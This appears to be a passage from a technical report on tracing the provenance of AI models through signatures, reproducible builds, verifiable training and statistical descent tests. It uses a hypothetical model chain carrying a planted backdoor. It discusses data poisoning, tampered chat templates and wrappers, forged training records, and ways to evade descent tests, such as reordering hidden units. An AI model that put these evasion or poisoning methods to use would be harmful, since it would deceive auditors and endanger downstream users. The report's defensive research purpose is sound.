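Atlas leaves out physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require protected environments in AIBoMGen, citing the history of such attacks, cost, and dependence on particular hardware. For large models, the more serious gap is the GPU, where most of the training happens. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as an unsolved integration problem. In later work, Spoczynski and Melara still say their GPU system will gain hardware attestation only with future Intel technology.

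Spoczynski and colleagues also say that Atlas lets verifiers detect inputs that a model's maker did not declare. This should hold for anything that enters a monitored step. But S's maker could generate the training text with B on an unmonitored computer and bring in the finished file. Atlas would hash the file correctly but have no record of B.

According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, Laminator uses a protected hardware environment to produce signed "property cards", which attest to facts about a model's training, behaviour or statistics. AICert uses a security chip to record which software a machine started with, and links that record to the training settings, dataset hashes and finished weights. Unlike AIBoMGen, AICert supports fine-tuning with Axolotl, a toolkit for language models, but it records only coarse information about what happens during the run.

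### The signed chain from A to D

Suppose every maker in the imaginary family used a system like these and acted honestly at each step. A verifier who holds D would hash it, find the signed statement with that hash as its subject, and see C's hash listed among the inputs. The verifier would then follow C's statement to B's, and B's to A's, in the same way.

| Model | What the verifier learns | What stays unknown |
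|---|---|---|
| D | The third party's machine ran a named quantization tool on `c41e...` at 4 bits | Whether rounding changed the behaviour |
| C | The hospital's cluster fine-tuned `b7d0...` on a file of patient notes with a given hash | What the notes contain, since the hospital can't publish them |
| B | B's developer tuned `a93f...` on a particular instruction dataset | Whether the examples were sound |
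| A | A's developer trained a new model on datasets with given hashes, using a given program | Whether anyone had planted examples in those datasets |

Signed attestations are a large improvement on unsigned declarations. The verifier knows exactly which files went into each step, and who or what attested to that. If C starts leaving side effects out of its summaries, an investigator can set aside some explanations, such as someone swapping B for another model in transit to the hospital.

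SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a SLSA level covers one build and sets no requirements for its inputs. If every dependency had to reach a level first, work would have to begin at the far end of the supply chain. So D could have provenance of the highest grade while A had none. The verifier has to check each link and decide separately whether to trust each signer.

### A valid chain from a poisoned model

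Now suppose that an attacker planted the drug-name backdoor by slipping examples into a public dataset, and that A's developer downloaded the dataset in good faith. The developer hashes the dataset with the planted examples in it. The platform trains A on exactly that data, in an untampered environment and with the declared settings, and A fits the planted examples along with the rest. The platform then hashes A and signs the record.

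B's developer checks A's signature, the hospital checks B's, and the third party checks C's. All four statements are true and all four signatures are valid, but every model may still contain the backdoor.

An attestation for a training step identifies the inputs, the process and the output. It does not describe what the model learned from the inputs, which is where the harm lies, so a better signature would not reveal a backdoor or poisoned data. A trusted execution environment would protect the training of a backdoored model just as well as that of a clean one.

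Software has a version of this problem. By its own account, SLSA doesn't address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It offers no solution to malicious producers of closed-source software, but with open-source software it can help by forcing the malicious behaviour into public source code, where reviewers can find it. SLSA's designers prefer to trust code over individuals because people can analyse code.

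That fallback is much weaker for models. Model A's provenance leads back to a dataset, which may be private and is probably far too large for anyone to read. Even if reviewers did read it, an example that plants a backdoor may not look suspicious by itself. Model A's weights don't help reviewers either, because nobody can work out the intended behaviour by reading billions of numbers.

Attestations could also cover a model's behaviour. CoSAI allows claims that "model X has property P", such as a score on a test, and Laminator is designed to produce such claims. The hospital could then demand a signed backdoor test along with the provenance. But the signature would only establish that someone ran the test and got the result. If the tester tried the wrong triggers, the test could report an attack success rate of zero for a backdoored model, and the signature would still be valid.

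### What signatures still contribute

Signing is still useful because many attacks don't go through the training data. An attacker might break into a site that hosts B and replace it with a backdoored copy. Google (2023) argued that users should ask whether someone could have replaced a model after publication, as they would with any other software. If the hospital checks the copy against the signature of B's developer, the hashes won't match and the hospital can reject the copy. CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor, which is fair as long as users check the signature and know whose to expect.

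Signatures also establish who is accountable. CoSAI recommends that users decide which identities they trust, and lower that trust when a signer turns out to have made a false claim. A's developer couldn't later deny having released `a93f...`, and investigators could examine everything else the developer had signed. Accountability is weaker when the signer is identified only by a bare key or a throwaway account.

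CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could clear a producer of blame for a copy that someone else altered. But if the signed original was already poisoned, the signature is evidence that it came from the producer.

Signed statements are most useful for tracing after someone discovers that A is poisoned. Investigators can search them for `a93f...` and follow the hashes to B, C and D. Maruseac (2025) describes combining model signatures, SLSA provenance and AI SBOMs to find which models trained on a poisoned dataset. Unsigned records could support the same search, but a supplier could edit its record after the discovery to name a different parent. If the original signed statement is in a public log, the supplier can't withdraw it unnoticed.

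Exact hashes can also narrow the search by distinguishing dataset versions that share a file name. If the attacker altered a dataset in March, models trained on the February file did not get the planted examples from it.

The value of signing therefore depends heavily on how attackers get in. Signing can stop a substituted file before anyone uses it, but it helps against poisoned data only after someone has found the problem by other means.

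### Files outside the signature

A valid signature on the weights does not protect other files that affect what the model does. A chat template arranges a conversation into the text that the model receives. Wrapper code may prepare the input and edit the output before the user sees it, and configuration files set options for both. Someone who changes these files can change the system's behaviour without altering the weights.

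Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models. They paired a modified wrapper with a matching configuration file, which together altered the output after the model had produced it. The alterations were harmless stand-ins, such as an added banner or disclaimer. Without any defence, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in their main comparison of defences.

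Arif and colleagues then considered partial signing, in which the publisher signs the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and configuration files. The attack still altered the model's behaviour in 75% to 82% of cases. Signing probably doesn't explain even that modest drop, since a check on the weights has no obvious way to affect an unsigned wrapper. They attribute rates below 100% to how each task displays and processes the output, and to filtering by the defences.

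Arif and colleagues say that signing the full bundle blocks the attack "by construction". They base this on how hashes work, not on a measured result. The argument is sound if the user checks for the original publisher's signature. Otherwise, the user could accept a modified bundle that an attacker has uploaded and fully signed under another name.

A publisher therefore needs to sign everything that can affect the system's behaviour: weights, adapters, tokenizer, templates, configuration and wrapper code. OMS can cover all of these in one manifest. Users need to verify just as thoroughly. CoSAI points out that a manifest lets them skip files they don't use, which saves time with large models, but they should still check the templates they use, even if these seem minor. Software should also refuse to load files that the manifest doesn't list. Faster methods that hash the weights in GPU memory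 need a separate check for text files that are never loaded there.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes how GGUF, a format for distributing quantized models, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights and loads it automatically. If the third party publishes D in this format, one hash covers both, so nobody can change the template afterwards without breaking the signature. But the third party may have written a new template when it packaged D. An attestation that lists only C's weights and the 4-bit setting would not record where that template came from.

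## Checking a record by repeating the step

Trusting a signed record of how D was made requires trusting whoever signed it. Anyone who has C could instead check the record by re-derivation, which means repeating a recorded step to see whether it yields the same file, bit for bit. They would quantize C again with the recorded settings and compare the result's hash with D's. If the hashes match, the third party's honesty about that step no longer matters.

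### Reproducible builds

Software developers have worked on this idea for more than a decade. Someone who downloads a program usually can't tell whether it came from the published source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, so a third party can rebuild the program and compare hashes. If an attacker had tampered with the publisher's build machine, the published file would not match the rebuilt one. Users then don't have to trust the publisher as long as one rebuilder is honest, though they still depend on someone inspecting the source code.

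Two builds of the same source often differ in trivial details, such as a date or folder name that ends up in the finished file. Developers either remove these details or record the build environment so that others can recreate it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible in the project's tests.

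### A test of 198 quantized models

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular quantized models a third party could check in this way. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. Repeating a quantization takes four main things:

- the full-precision weights
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (statistics from running the model on sample text, which tell the program which weights matter most)
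- the recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor (one of the blocks of numbers that make up the weights)
- the environment, including the version of the quantization program, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings

None of the 198 repositories disclosed enough to pass. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any importance matrix were retrievable, and only the record of the environment was missing. That number falls to 111 if the repository itself has to supply the full-precision weights rather than rely on a public base model. Nineteen model cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the free program most of this community uses, but none listed the compiler or processor type.

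The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so even a careful publisher's file would have failed on its metadata.

A verifier can also guess settings that a record leaves out. Liu and Tsai tried this on a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by one publisher. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two settings that the cards left out. One was the exact recipe, which kept some tensors at a higher precision than the standard 4-bit or 8-bit preset would. The other was a compiler setting that controls how the processor rounds. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM.

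The file that failed on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor of the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and none matched.

The 0 of 198 result measures what publishers disclose and doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. A verifier can read the recipe from the finished file, and the default x86 build already has the right rounding setting, so at least three of the 198 would pass if the verifier were willing to guess. How many more would pass is unknown. The successful trials all used files from one publisher, who discloses more than most, so they are weak evidence about files from the other 60 publishers.

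### How rounding changes the stored weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. If it rounds the product before subtracting, 1.3653 becomes 1.37 and the result is 0.01. Some processors can do both operations at once and round only at the end, which gives 0.0053. Real machines keep many more digits, so the difference is far smaller, but not always zero.

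Quantization can turn this tiny gap into a different file. The program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. The scale sets the spacing between the levels that weights can be rounded to. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks. It then stores a different scale, and often different values for the weights in that block.

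Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights on both an ARM machine and an x86 machine. The two machines produced different files for three of the four quantization types they tried. When they switched off the combined operation, the files matched for all four types. In the 4-bit file, the rounding difference had changed only 0.22% of the weights and had no measurable effect on quality. A contributor has proposed making the matching behaviour the default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

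Accepting a file that is merely close is unsafe, because only an exact match rules out very small edits to the weights that change a model's answers. Liu and Tsai made such an edit to the weights for one word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The changes stayed below the threshold of every statistical test they had devised for spotting tampering.

The importance matrix is another obstacle. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text with the same release of the program, and none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. Using the recalculated matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the original matrix, and the record should include its hash.

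### Repeating the step that made D

To check D, a verifier would fetch the copy of C with the hash `c41e...` and the third party's importance matrix, recipe and build settings, then run the quantization again. A match would show that D's weights are C's weights converted to 4 bits with no other changes, so the third party didn't plant a backdoor during the conversion. The verifier should check the chat template separately, because GGUF keeps it in the metadata and Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors. They left out the metadata because the quantization program writes local file paths into it.

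A match does not show that C was clean. If C inherited the drug-name backdoor from A, an honest quantization of C carries it over, and repeating the quantization gives the same poisoned file. Liu and Tsai say that re-derivation cannot detect this, nor can it detect backdoors that an attacker designs to appear only after quantization. A match also shows which importance matrix the third party used, but not that the matrix was harmless.

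This still helps an investigator looking for the cause. If D misbehaves but its weights match the output of the repeated quantization step, that step was done as recorded, and the investigator can move on to C.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

Checking C in the same way means repeating the hospital's fine-tuning, which requires the patient notes and about as much compute as the original run.

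Even with the notes, a rerun would probably produce different weights. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and adds up the partial results. Because the GPU rounds after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and the order depends on the type of GPU and how many are in use. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and still got different weights.

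### Making training repeatable

Srivastava and colleagues made training reproducible across different hardware by having the trainer calculate at higher precision than the model needs, round after each operation, and log the rounding direction for values near a rounding boundary. An auditor who copies those rounding choices ends up with identical weights. If the results disagree, the two sides compare hashes of the weights at the halfway point, then keep halving the section that contains the first disagreement until they find the step where they diverged, which is the only step a judge has to examine.

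*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of every sum, every batch of data and every exchange between machines, so anyone can replay a single step of its training run on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash.

The numbers in 4-bit training are so short that an ordinary 32-bit total can often hold their sum exactly, and an exact sum is the same whatever order the numbers are added in. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks whether the total can hold the exact sum and does a slower exact calculation when it can't.

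| Work | Model | Hardware with identical results | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights, fine-tuned | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, 1.6 billion weights, trained from scratch | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | About 5 times as long |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–77% more than ordinary 4-bit training, depending on model and input size |

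The last result is the most encouraging for fine-tuning, because 200 steps on an 8-billion-weight model is close to what a hospital might run. But it applies only to training in one 4-bit format, and Rhyner and colleagues built a way to get identical results rather than a complete audit system.

Repeating a whole pretraining run is too expensive for most auditors, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check individual steps until they have covered the entire run. Checking only some of the steps is a weak defense against a backdoor because an attacker may need to alter very few. Open-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps. If an attacker had used undeclared data in 50 of them, an audit of 1,000 random steps would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 50. A fine-tune is much shorter, so an auditor could reasonably repeat all of it.

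In *Verde* (2025), several trainers do the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. This works as long as at least one trainer is honest and the trainers don't all share a fault.

The known attack on Srivastava and colleagues' method exploits the rounding log. With n close calls, a dishonest trainer could in principle choose which of 2ⁿ slightly different models to publish. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to insert a chosen backdoor, since every option still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis for later work.

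Exact replay catches a trainer who secretly adds poisoned examples, which Donaghy and colleagues present as its main security benefit. Like a signature, it doesn't catch poisoned examples in the declared data.

### Training transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a check that tolerates small differences between runs. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and accepts the record if each one ends close enough to the next saved weights. This gives statistical evidence that the saved sequence came from real training, but it takes a lot of storage. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that saving GPT-2 at every step would take 2.78 GB each time, more than 140 times the size of their rounding logs.

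The tolerance gives attackers room to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) includes examples of records that pass despite containing an update that honest training could not have produced, which is the kind of forgery someone hiding a backdoor would want. The attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) work only if the forger can modify the training data, which is easy for a dishonest model maker.

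A later version, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), is secure against a rational attacker who wants to avoid the cost of training. Assuming this motive is sensible when people are paid for computing work, but it fits backdoors badly, because someone planting one may be willing to pay more than a full training run costs.

Proof-of-training-data tries to check which data the trainer used. It relies on models briefly fitting recent examples too closely. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this may not always happen, although they say the method resists several of the attacks on proof-of-learning. A more serious problem for tracing, which Donaghy and colleagues raise, is that a few planted examples can be enough for a backdoor, and a statistical test could easily miss so few.

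A more recent proposal, *Training Witnesses* (2026), aims to prove either that a trainer used a given dataset or that it did not. It relies on fast fingerprints of the model's state at each step. If this works for large models, an investigator with a known poisoned dataset could rule out some models without trusting their makers' lists.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

All the methods so far require the verifier to see the training data or trust someone who has. A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital show that it had fine-tuned B as declared without revealing the patient notes. Trusted hardware could also keep the notes private and is much faster, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker.

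The hospital would first publish commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the contents of the weights and the notes without revealing them. It would then express each training step as a very large set of equations over whole numbers and produce a proof that they all hold. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of a false proof passing is negligible.

These proofs have become far more practical for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. LoRA suits these proofs because the base model stays fixed and only the small adapter changes.

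Proving a training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to produce the commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step itself. A single pass through 10,000 patient notes, one at a time, would need two to four weeks of proving on one GPU, not counting the commitments. That might be acceptable for a medical model that changes once a year, but most people who publish fine-tunes would not pay for it.

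In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report a much faster 17 to 31 seconds per step, and tie each proof to a signed-off list of data sources. It is hard to know how much of an advance this is, because Xia and colleagues list the size of the model in that paper as not reported.

Known attacks exploit what the proof doesn't check. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes an attack on proofs that a model produced a given answer. The attack uses weights that make the calculation trivial. With proofs of fine-tuning, a verifier similarly has to confirm that the committed starting weights are B's. The verifier also can't look for poisoned examples in the notes, because they stay hidden.

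Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving the finished model's test results instead. The model's maker commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the maker proves how the model scored on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted.

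This could help determine whether C still has the backdoor, though it wouldn't show that C came from B. An auditor who knew the drug name could test C without seeing its weights, and the hospital couldn't substitute a cleaner model after seeing the questions.

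## How complete public lineage records are, and how missing parents are found

Repeating a training step, or proving it cryptographically, only helps if someone recorded the step. For most public models, the only record is whatever the uploader entered on a Hugging Face page. Two large studies from 2026 show how much these pages leave out. When a page doesn't name a parent, an investigator can sometimes show that one model descends from another by testing the models themselves.

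### What 97,940 generated AI SBOMs contain

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) took a snapshot of 2.9 million public Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's free AI SBOM generator on each one. The generator collects what it can find on the model's page and in its files, and writes the result in CycloneDX format. The study therefore measures what a program can extract from public pages and files, which may be less than the models' makers know.

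The generator also gives each record a completeness score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, works out what share of each category is filled in, and multiplies that share by the points available.

| Category | Points available | Average share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
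| External links | 10 | 68.0% |

These averages come to about 57 points. Penalties for missing fields that the generator treats as critical or important bring the mean down to 54.3. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

The perfect result for required fields provides almost no information about the models. The four fields hold the format's name and version, a serial number and the record's version. The generator can fill in all four itself, so a model with an empty page still gets 20 points.

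None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted is for a parent model, so a record's score does not depend on whether it lists the model's ancestors. The closest field is `informationAboutTraining`, a free-text field where a converter might put the parent link, and it was empty in all 97,940 records. Such a uniform result probably reflects the generator more than the uploaders, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

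The dataset field is more informative because it varies. It was filled in for 38,542 models, or 39%. The rate was 65% for models whose pages linked to a research paper and 35% for the rest. A filled field can still be useless, as nearly every record had a description but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders.

The score has little to do with a model's descent. Many of the 269 records that shared the study's top score were for quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. D, the third party's 4-bit version of the hospital's model, is also a quantized copy, and its record could get the top score without naming C.

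### Missing parents and missing step types

Ajibode and colleagues looked at lineage directly, using 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot. For 167,089 of them (52.7%), the entry for how the model was derived, which they call its reuse method, was empty. They searched each model's configuration file, tags and name for keywords such as "lora" or "4bit". This was a fairly generous test, since a model could qualify through its name alone.

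They then trained a classifier to fill in the missing step types from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Quantized models, for example, often have a setting for the number of bits. The classifier was right for about 83% of the 16,579 models set aside for testing. Adding its predictions raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788.

Ajibode and colleagues describe this as an expansion of 75.9%, but the number of chains more than quadrupled, which is a rise of 314%. The 75.9% is the share of the final chains that had been invisible before:

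(131,788 − 31,795) ÷ 131,788 = 75.9%

Some of the new chains will have wrong labels, since about one prediction in six is wrong. If errors are independent, both labels in a chain with two predicted steps will be right only about 69% of the time. Ajibode and colleagues argue that their later filtering greatly reduces this problem. However, the filter removes models whose parents they couldn't match to a model in their collection, so it wouldn't catch a wrong step type.

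More importantly for tracing, the classifier doesn't find parents. All 131,788 chains depend on parents already listed in the models' own files or pages. If C's page lists B but doesn't mention fine-tuning, the descent query still finds C, but the investigator doesn't know what kind of step produced it. If the page leaves out B, the query misses C. The classifier might correctly label C a fine-tune, but it couldn't identify which model the hospital had fine-tuned.

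According to Ajibode and colleagues, Hugging Face's family-tree display leaves out models that name a parent but not the method used to derive them, so people who rely on the display can miss those models.

Missing parents are harder to count. Ajibode and colleagues found some entry for the starting model in 93.5% of cases, but many of these entries don't identify a traceable model. One quantized model listed its parent as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`, a temporary local folder. Removing the entries that couldn't be matched to a model in the study's collection left 150,951 parent-child pairs, so at most 48% of the models had a parent that an investigator could trace within the collection.

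Some of the other 52% are base models with no parent, and others name a real parent that the collection didn't include. The true share of missing parents is therefore unknown, but it is clearly large enough to matter.

Ajibode and colleagues also kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model when they built their chains. This avoids counting a merge several times, but it leaves the other parents untraceable in those chains, just as if the model's maker had forgotten to list them.

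Uploaders seem particularly likely to leave fine-tuning unlabelled. When the predictions were added, chains consisting only of fine-tuning rose from 39% to 57% of the total, while chains consisting only of merging fell from 17% to 4%.

### How gaps add up along a chain

A search from A would find D about 73% of the time if each of the three links between them had a 90% chance of being declared. At 50%, again assuming that the links are independent, the figure drops to ½ × ½ × ½, or one time in eight. The chances at 50% for all six of A's descendants are as follows, counting the link from teacher to student like any other:

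| Model | Chance that a search from A finds it |
|---|---|
| B and N | 50% each |
| M | 34% |
| C and S | 25% each |
| D | 12.5% |

On average, the search would find about two of the six.

Establishing that B came from A, a single link near the start, would raise the expected number found from 2.0 to 3.2, because C, D, M and S can all be reached through B. An investigator with limited time should therefore begin with possible children of A that have many descendants.

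### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Both studies cover only public models on Hugging Face, but commercial products can also use another company's base model. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Composer 2 is much like the hospital's model C, except that its users reach it through Cursor's product and don't receive the weights. If someone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a search of Hugging Face would turn up public fine-tunes and quantized copies but not Composer 2. Cursor's customers would have to learn of the connection from Cursor or from someone who had worked it out.

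Once customers know the base model, they know to ask questions. To answer them, Cursor would also need to identify the exact version of Kimi K2.5 it started from and any other models or datasets it used. A machine-readable record with those details would let customers find the connection themselves. Without one, outsiders need a way to test whether one model descends from another.

### Comparing two sets of weights

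Statistical tests of descent start from the null hypothesis that, roughly, two models are unrelated. They usually produce a p-value, which is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable, while one of 0.00000001 is very hard to explain by chance.

The most sensitive tests use the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of the null hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. These tests need the full weights of both models, but no training data or cooperation from either developer.

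The main idea depends on hidden units, the thousands of small processing elements inside each layer. Their order is arbitrary. If someone swapped unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model would give the same answers as before. Unit 5 in one model therefore has no particular reason to resemble unit 5 in another model that started from different random weights. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts the units without moving them, so unit 5 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 in its parent. The test works like this:

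1. Compare every unit in a layer of the first model with every unit in the same layer of the second.
2. Pair up the units so that their total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 5 matched to unit 5 and so on.
4. Convert the result to a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

For unrelated models, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle, so the p-values are exact under standard training methods, whatever the models' training data.

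Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. Their two main tests gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88 when they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models. They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, and confirmed that it was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

A variant of the test works on models with different architectures and can show which parts they share. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the variant to identify which layers of the larger model had probably gone into the smaller one.

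The tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. A tiny p-value for B and N would show that they share an origin, but B could have come from N, N from B, or both from A. An investigator would need release dates or other evidence to work out which.

### Comparing answers

Nobody outside Cursor can run a weight test on Composer 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspected parent and child and counts how often both produce the same next token.

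Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models known not to be ancestors of the child. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the child agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with that control. The tester reports descent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose C agrees with A on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 540. The p-value for that comparison is about 0.00015, well below 0.005, the strictest threshold the correction would set. If C had agreed with the closest control on 610 prompts, the test would have been inconclusive.

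Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. When they used 3,000 prompts per model and searched with no particular parent in mind, 90–95% of the parent-child links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the links that existed. Nearly all the links they reported were real when they started with one suspected parent, as an investigator who already knows about A would.

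The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two medical models may agree often just because they do the same job, so a fair test of the hospital's model needs other medical models as controls. The controls must also come from outside the family. If the investigator used N as a control without knowing that it came from A, N's agreement with C could hide the link between C and A.

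Sending more prompts helped Nikolić and colleagues find more of the real links between models, but it also picked up small similarities between unrelated models, so more of the reported links were wrong. Zhu and colleagues saw a related problem when they compared models' output probabilities without controls. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the original Llama did, even though the original Llama is unrelated to Llama 2.

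Similar answers are therefore useful for identifying possible parent models, but they are weaker evidence than matching weights. Testing Composer 2 this way would also require sending it short prompts without the instructions that a coding tool normally adds.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to get exact p-values without the suspect model's weights. Language models remember examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so a trained model retains traces of the order in which it saw its data.

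Developers usually shuffle their data before training. An unrelated model can't reflect the order of that shuffle, even if it was trained on the same documents. To test the null hypothesis that a suspect model is independent of the developer's training run, the tester measures the probability that the model assigns to each of a large sample of training examples, then checks whether examples that came later in the developer's training run tend to have higher probabilities.

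The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used about 100,000 tokens for models based on Pythia and 5 million for those based on OLMo, two families whose developers have published their training data. They tested more than 40 fine-tunes and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six.

The test also exposed an error in a public record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works, was trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was actually trained on the version with duplicates. If only one version had contained poisoned examples, anyone relying on the documentation would have been wrong about whether the model was trained on them.

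The test's main drawback is that it requires the order of the training data. A's developer could run it privately, and so could Moonshot AI if it had kept the order for Kimi K2.5, but most outsiders could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

They also developed tests that need only text from the suspect model. The more sensitive test repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001. This could help trace the parent of a student such as S if its maker still had the training text, because A's developer could test whether a relative of A had produced it. However,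 the test takes a lot of computation for large models, and in small trials it lost power once the model that produced the text had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

### What defeats the tests

Heavy retraining has little effect on the weight tests. Llemma, a mathematics model based on Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test comparing the two models still gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent.

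The other tests are more vulnerable to further training. Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive fine-tuning can make a child's answers too different from its parent's to match. The data-order test mostly needs more queries as retraining increases. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the original order after an OLMo model had trained on 544 billion further tokens, but they used 64 million tokens of queries.

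Three Pythia fine-tunes came closest to evading the data-order test, with p-values above 10⁻⁵. All three had become much worse at predicting the original training text, which Kuditipudi and colleagues interpret as the trade-off for evading detection. Some attackers might accept that trade-off, since a specialised model can get worse at general text and still perform well on its own task.

Someone could easily defeat the exact weight test by fine-tuning A and then reordering the hidden units before publishing the model. The model would give exactly the same answers as before the reordering, but its weights would no longer line up with A's. The two query-based tests would be unaffected because they don't use the weights.

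Zhu and colleagues designed a second weight test to handle this. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which must be moved together if the unit is moved. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but in their trials it gave almost zero for every related pair of models and an even spread of values for the 141 unrelated pairs. It also worked after they replaced a layer's main processing block with one trained from scratch to imitate it. They replaced only one block at a time, so an attacker who replaced all of them might have a better chance of evading the test.

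**Distillation** alone leaves no link between models' weights for the weight tests to detect. S started from another company's base model, so its weights are independent of B's no matter how much of B's text it learned from. Zhu and colleagues did detect a link between GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, most likely because the student's makers started it from some of GPT-2's layers.

Comparing answers is more likely to work on S, because distillation trains the student to answer like the teacher. But S should also resemble the base model that supplied its weights, possibly more than it resembles the teacher. The data-order test might detect a faint trace of A's training through B's text, though a student's link to A is much less direct than a fine-tune's.

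An attacker could also alter a model's answers to avoid a match. Nikolić and colleagues leave such evasion outside the scope of their test.

### Descent from a poisoned model

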